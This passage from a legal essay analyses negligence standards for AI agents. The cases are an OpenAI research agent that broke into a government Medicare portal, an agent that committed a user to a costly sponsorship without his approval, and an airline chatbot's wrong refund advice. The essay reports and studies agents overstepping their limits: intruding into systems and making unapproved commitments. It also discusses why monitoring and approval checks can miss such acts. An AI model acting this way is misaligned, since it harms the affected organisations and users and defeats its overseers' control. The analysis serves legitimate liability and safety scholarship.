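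The later period is harder to defend because a short warning costs so little. Suppose there was a one in 10,000 chance on each of those 29 days that a criminal would find the same weakness and cause A$20 million of damage. The expected loss is A$2,000 a day, far more than the cost of an email saying the portal might have a problem. The common law rarely requires a stranger to warn others of a danger, but OpenAI's own agent had used the weakness. Even so, Services Australia could recover damages for the delay only if the delay caused it a loss.

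### Skill without judgement

The agent found a weakness that Services Australia's staff had missed and then needed several days to confirm. But it was worse than most junior researchers at knowing what to do when it couldn't get a figure from a government website. They would write to the agency or report that the figure isn't public.

This unevenness is more dangerous than the kind Epoch found when testing models on its staff's work. A model that misreads its own experiment produces a bad report. The agent in the portal was good at getting past obstacles but bad at recognising which ones it should leave alone, so its skill made its poor judgement more harmful.

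The superior-skill rule doesn't fit this case well. Cavallino should have used what he knew about empty trailers to protect other drivers, whereas the agent should not have used its skill. The agent was more like a locksmith who is sent to collect a parcel and picks the lock when nobody answers the door. An ordinary courier would have left because they couldn't open it. An employer who sends a locksmith needs to be surer of their judgement, and can't assess that by testing how quickly they collect parcels.

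Comparing the agent with a careful person is also difficult because a person who deliberately entered a government system without permission might be committing a crime, not just being careless. To apply the same distinction, a court might have to decide whether the agent "knew" that it lacked permission. The court can avoid that question by asking whether OpenAI took reasonable care to prevent the intrusion.

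Even then, a claim could fail because of the kind of harm. If nobody opened a medical record, the main loss is the time Services Australia's staff spent investigating and repairing the portal. That loss is largely financial, and courts are less willing to find a duty to prevent financial losses. Product liability may not help much either, since OpenAI had not released the model to anyone.

### No miles to count

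Waymo can divide its crashes by miles driven, but a general agent has no equally good unit. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Suppose it covered two billion and found 20 intrusions, or one in every 100 million runs. That rate would understate the risk if most of the runs were mathematics problems that gave the agent no opportunity to break into anything. If only 20,000 runs involved a live website that refused the agent's request, the rate among those runs would be one in 1,000.

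Miles also vary, as the dispute over Waymo's human baseline in San Francisco showed, but every mile on a public road exposes someone to a moving car, while a run can be anything from a one-second calculation to a project that takes days. Intrusions are also easier to miss than crashes. The OpenAI intrusion took 54 days to come to light, and anyone calculating a rate would have to guess how many others had gone undetected.

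The combined-rate standard would also need a human rate for the same activity. People who look up health statistics almost never break into the database, so an agent that broke in once in a million searches would probably fail the standard. If the activity were "using the internet", the human rate would include break-ins by professional criminals, and the same agent might pass easily.

An airline could at least compare its chatbot with its call centre. If 2% of the chatbot's answers were wrong and 3% of the staff's were, the airline would owe Moffatt nothing under the combined-rate standard. But if the chatbot selected from prepared answers, it may have given the same wrong one to everyone who asked about claiming the lower fare after a trip.

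The concept of an operating domain applies only partly to agents outside driving. Air Canada's chatbot had something like an operating domain, because it answered questions about a single airline, and staff could have checked its answers against each of the company's policies. An agent with access to the web can reach millions of sites, and it isn't always obvious what their owners allow. No rules for data online are as clear as the Highway Code or a red light. OpenAI thought it was unclear how much of the data its agents retrieved from Victoria's health department should have been accessible.

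A company can create an operating domain by limiting what the agent can reach. After the breaches, OpenAI cut its research environments off from the live internet and gave its models stored copies of web pages instead. This does little harm in training, when no customer needs the answer, but an agent limited to stored pages couldn't book a flight for someone.

Users also choose an agent's tasks, so no developer could test every request in advance. A robotaxi passenger picks the destination, but Waymo's software decides how to drive there. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). The organisers threatened to bar Heyneman when he said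 he couldn't pay, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

Comparing an agent with a careful person transfers from driving to other settings better than using accident rates does. A court could adapt Widen and Koopman's Computer Driver test by asking what a careful assistant would have done. No careful assistant would commit an employer to a $31,000 payment without checking. However, the adapted test helps a court after the harm more than it helps a developer decide beforehand whether an agent is ready.

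### Custom among AI developers

If the agent's record is a poor guide, a court can look at how its developers work. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) asks whether people who build AI models should be held to a professional standard, as doctors are. By his account, the jury in an American malpractice case decides only whether the professional departed from customary practice, and it cannot find the custom itself unreasonable. An English judge occasionally can, after *Bolitho*.

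Choi would reserve this treatment for occupations that meet three conditions. The work must depend on judgement because the field is not an exact science, bad judgement must carry a high risk of harm, and the service must be essential to society. He had argued earlier that software development qualified. In 2024 he thought AI did not yet qualify, mainly because it was not essential, so he preferred strict liability for the time being. In his view, as AI became part of ordinary life, courts could move to the professional standard where experts disagreed, and to ordinary reasonable care where they could agree on a baseline.

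Under strict liability, OpenAI would have to pay for any legally recognised loss to Services Australia, however careful OpenAI had been. The rule is harder to apply to Moffatt's case because the decision doesn't mention who built the chatbot. If Air Canada bought it from another company, a rule for AI modelers would not determine what the airline owed its customers.

In the longer term, the result would depend on which part of the work the court examined. Experts may well disagree about how to train an agent to respect other people's limits, but they are less likely to disagree about whether an experimental model without full safeguards should have unrestricted access to live government websites. Restricting that access would be a matter of ordinary care, as would checking that an airline chatbot's answers match the airline's refund policy.

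The weakness of a customary standard is that a whole industry may be careless. According to Smalley and Greig, Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations. If the leading developers all gave agents similar freedom during testing, each could defend itself by citing the others' practice. Livesey refused to let herbalists set their own standard in this way.

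A court could instead expect an AI developer to know what computer security specialists know. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, told Smalley and Greig that he saw a very traditional lesson in the incidents, which is that nobody should rely on a thing to contain itself. On that view, OpenAI would not have needed experience with rogue agents to see the need for outside limits.

### Four safeguards a court could check

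Yao proposes a more specific test, the Reasonable Agent Standard, which concerns the design of the agent and its interface. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together, in which partners make plans that fit together, adjust to each other and know what they are both trying to do. Yao claims only that AI agents seem to do this, which leads people to trust them as they would a competent partner.

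The standard requires developers to build in four safeguards:

1. **Constraint verification gates.** Before an action that is irreversible, affects other people, involves significant money or has legal consequences, the agent must describe what it plans to do and get a person's approval.
2. **Epistemic transparency.** When someone might rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the interface must show the sources and how uncertain the answer is.
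3. **Runtime grounding.** During a long or sensitive task, the system must check from time to time that the agent is still doing what the user wanted.
4. **Forensic logging.** The company must keep records of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can secretly alter. A court can hold missing records against the company.

A court could establish whether these features existed without understanding how the model works. The gates also suit agents with jagged capability, because they depend on what the agent is about to do, not on how capable people think it is. They resemble the heating agent's frost thermostat in that respect. A gate on large payments would have saved Heyneman's money even if nobody had foreseen that an agent might buy a sponsorship.

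The standard works less well in *Moffatt*. The relevant safeguard is transparency, and the chatbot's reply did link to a page with the correct rule. An airline could therefore meet a requirement to cite its source even though its answer contradicted that source. Yao would also want the chatbot to indicate how uncertain its answer was, and would partly blame people who ignore clear advice to check. That is reasonable for the lawyers in *Mata*, who had a professional duty to verify their citations. But the tribunal in *Moffatt* refused to make an airline customer check one part of a website against another, and a warning under every answer might just shift the losses from mistakes onto customers.

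The Medicare breach exposes a different gap. According to OpenAI, the agent was trying to find the spending figure the whole time, so a check on whether it was still pursuing its task could have found nothing wrong. Yao's own method for classifying incidents supports this. It distinguishes adopting a new aim from using unauthorised means to achieve the assigned one, and the agent in the portal did the latter.

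An approval gate would have been more useful, because entering another organisation's system affects other people and may be illegal. But if the agent has to recognise when it needs approval, the poor judgement that led it into the portal could also lead it not to ask. The control has to operate outside the agent, as a block on network access does. In automated training there may be nobody available to give approval, so the system should refuse these actions by default.

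Logs alone would not have been enough to stop the agent either. OpenAI evidently had records good enough to reconstruct the breach months later, but nobody was alerted at the time. A stricter version of the fourth safeguard would require the company to monitor its records as well as keep them.

Yao accepts that nobody has tested whether the safeguards work in practice. Users may approve everything out of habit, and too many signs of uncertainty may overwhelm them instead of making them careful. McGee treated Autopilot's lockouts as an inconvenience, and a busy office worker could treat an agent's requests for approval the same way. Because the company that may be liable also controls the logs, Yao wants courts to be suspicious of gaps in them.

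### Whether the company had to foresee it

OpenAI called the Australian breaches "a new kind of cyber incident". In an American negligence case, a company might use that novelty to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Courts in some states still ask whether the harm was foreseeable before they recognise any duty of care. Abungu thinks the argument should rarely succeed at that stage.

In one of Abungu's examples, an agent that controls a home turns on the electric stove while the resident is asleep. Something nearby catches fire, and the resident is burned. The developer may not have foreseen this exact sequence, but it could have foreseen that an autonomous agent might malfunction and injure someone. Abungu wants courts to treat that broad category of harm as foreseeable and recognise a duty. Courts would still look closely at the facts when deciding whether the developer breached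 the duty and whether the injury was too remote a result.

The justification is that developers choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability when they build agents that are hard to understand, so they should not benefit from the unpredictability. This is only partly convincing because, as Yao notes, researchers still can't reliably explain what happens inside a neural network, so a developer may have no equally capable but more transparent model to choose. The argument is stronger where the developer clearly had a choice, such as whether to connect an experimental agent to the live internet.

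Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury under American law, so as it stands it does not apply to either case. Extending it to other losses would have made no difference in Moffatt, because the tribunal easily found a duty, and anyone can foresee that a chatbot may get a refund policy wrong. In the Medicare case, the extension would mean that OpenAI could not avoid a duty just because no agent was known to have entered a government system before.

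The court would still have to decide what precautions OpenAI should have taken by 19 June, before the Hugging Face breach made the danger obvious in July. Relaxing the foreseeability requirement at the duty stage would therefore help a claimant establish a duty, but it would do little to settle whether the developer breached that duty. It also wouldn't settle how to treat a careful developer who knows that an agent has gaps in its ability but doesn't know where they are.

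### One rule or several

In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey doubt that any single rule will work. They argue that the law of civil wrongs has moved over the centuries from many separate rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care. They think AI calls for more variety, with negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation applying to different uses and different kinds of harm. They reject treating all AI as a product, treating all of it as a service, or giving all of it the immunity that Section 230, an American statute, gives websites for what other people post.

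They are less worried than many scholars about how hard it is to see inside AI systems, because a court can often judge the defendant's conduct, or the result, without knowing how the software reached its decision. *Moffatt* supports this view. The tribunal knew almost nothing about the chatbot and did not need to, because it could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy. Ordinary negligence is enough for such a case, and strict liability would have led to the same award.

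The Medicare breach may need a different rule. Legislation could require a developer to report an intrusion within a few days of discovering it, and fine the developer for missing the deadline even if nobody could prove a loss. That would deal with the 29-day delay better than a negligence claim. If an agent did open medical records, patients might sue for invasion of privacy. Abraham and Sharkey think courts can apply some wrongs of that kind to AI without examining its state of mind, so a court would not have to decide what the agent "knew" about permission.

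Deciding which rule applies would be difficult because the same general agent might answer a question about refunds and then search for health statistics. Heyneman's agent did several jobs in one night, from finding contacts to agreeing to a payment. A court would have to classify each task, and companies would argue for whichever description led to the most lenient rule, much as they might give a chatbot a modest label to lower its standard of care.

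Choosing the rule by the kind of harm would be simpler, because a court can usually tell whether a claimant has lost money, privacy or health. But it would help developers less in deciding what precautions to take, because one mistake by a general-purpose agent could cause any of these losses.
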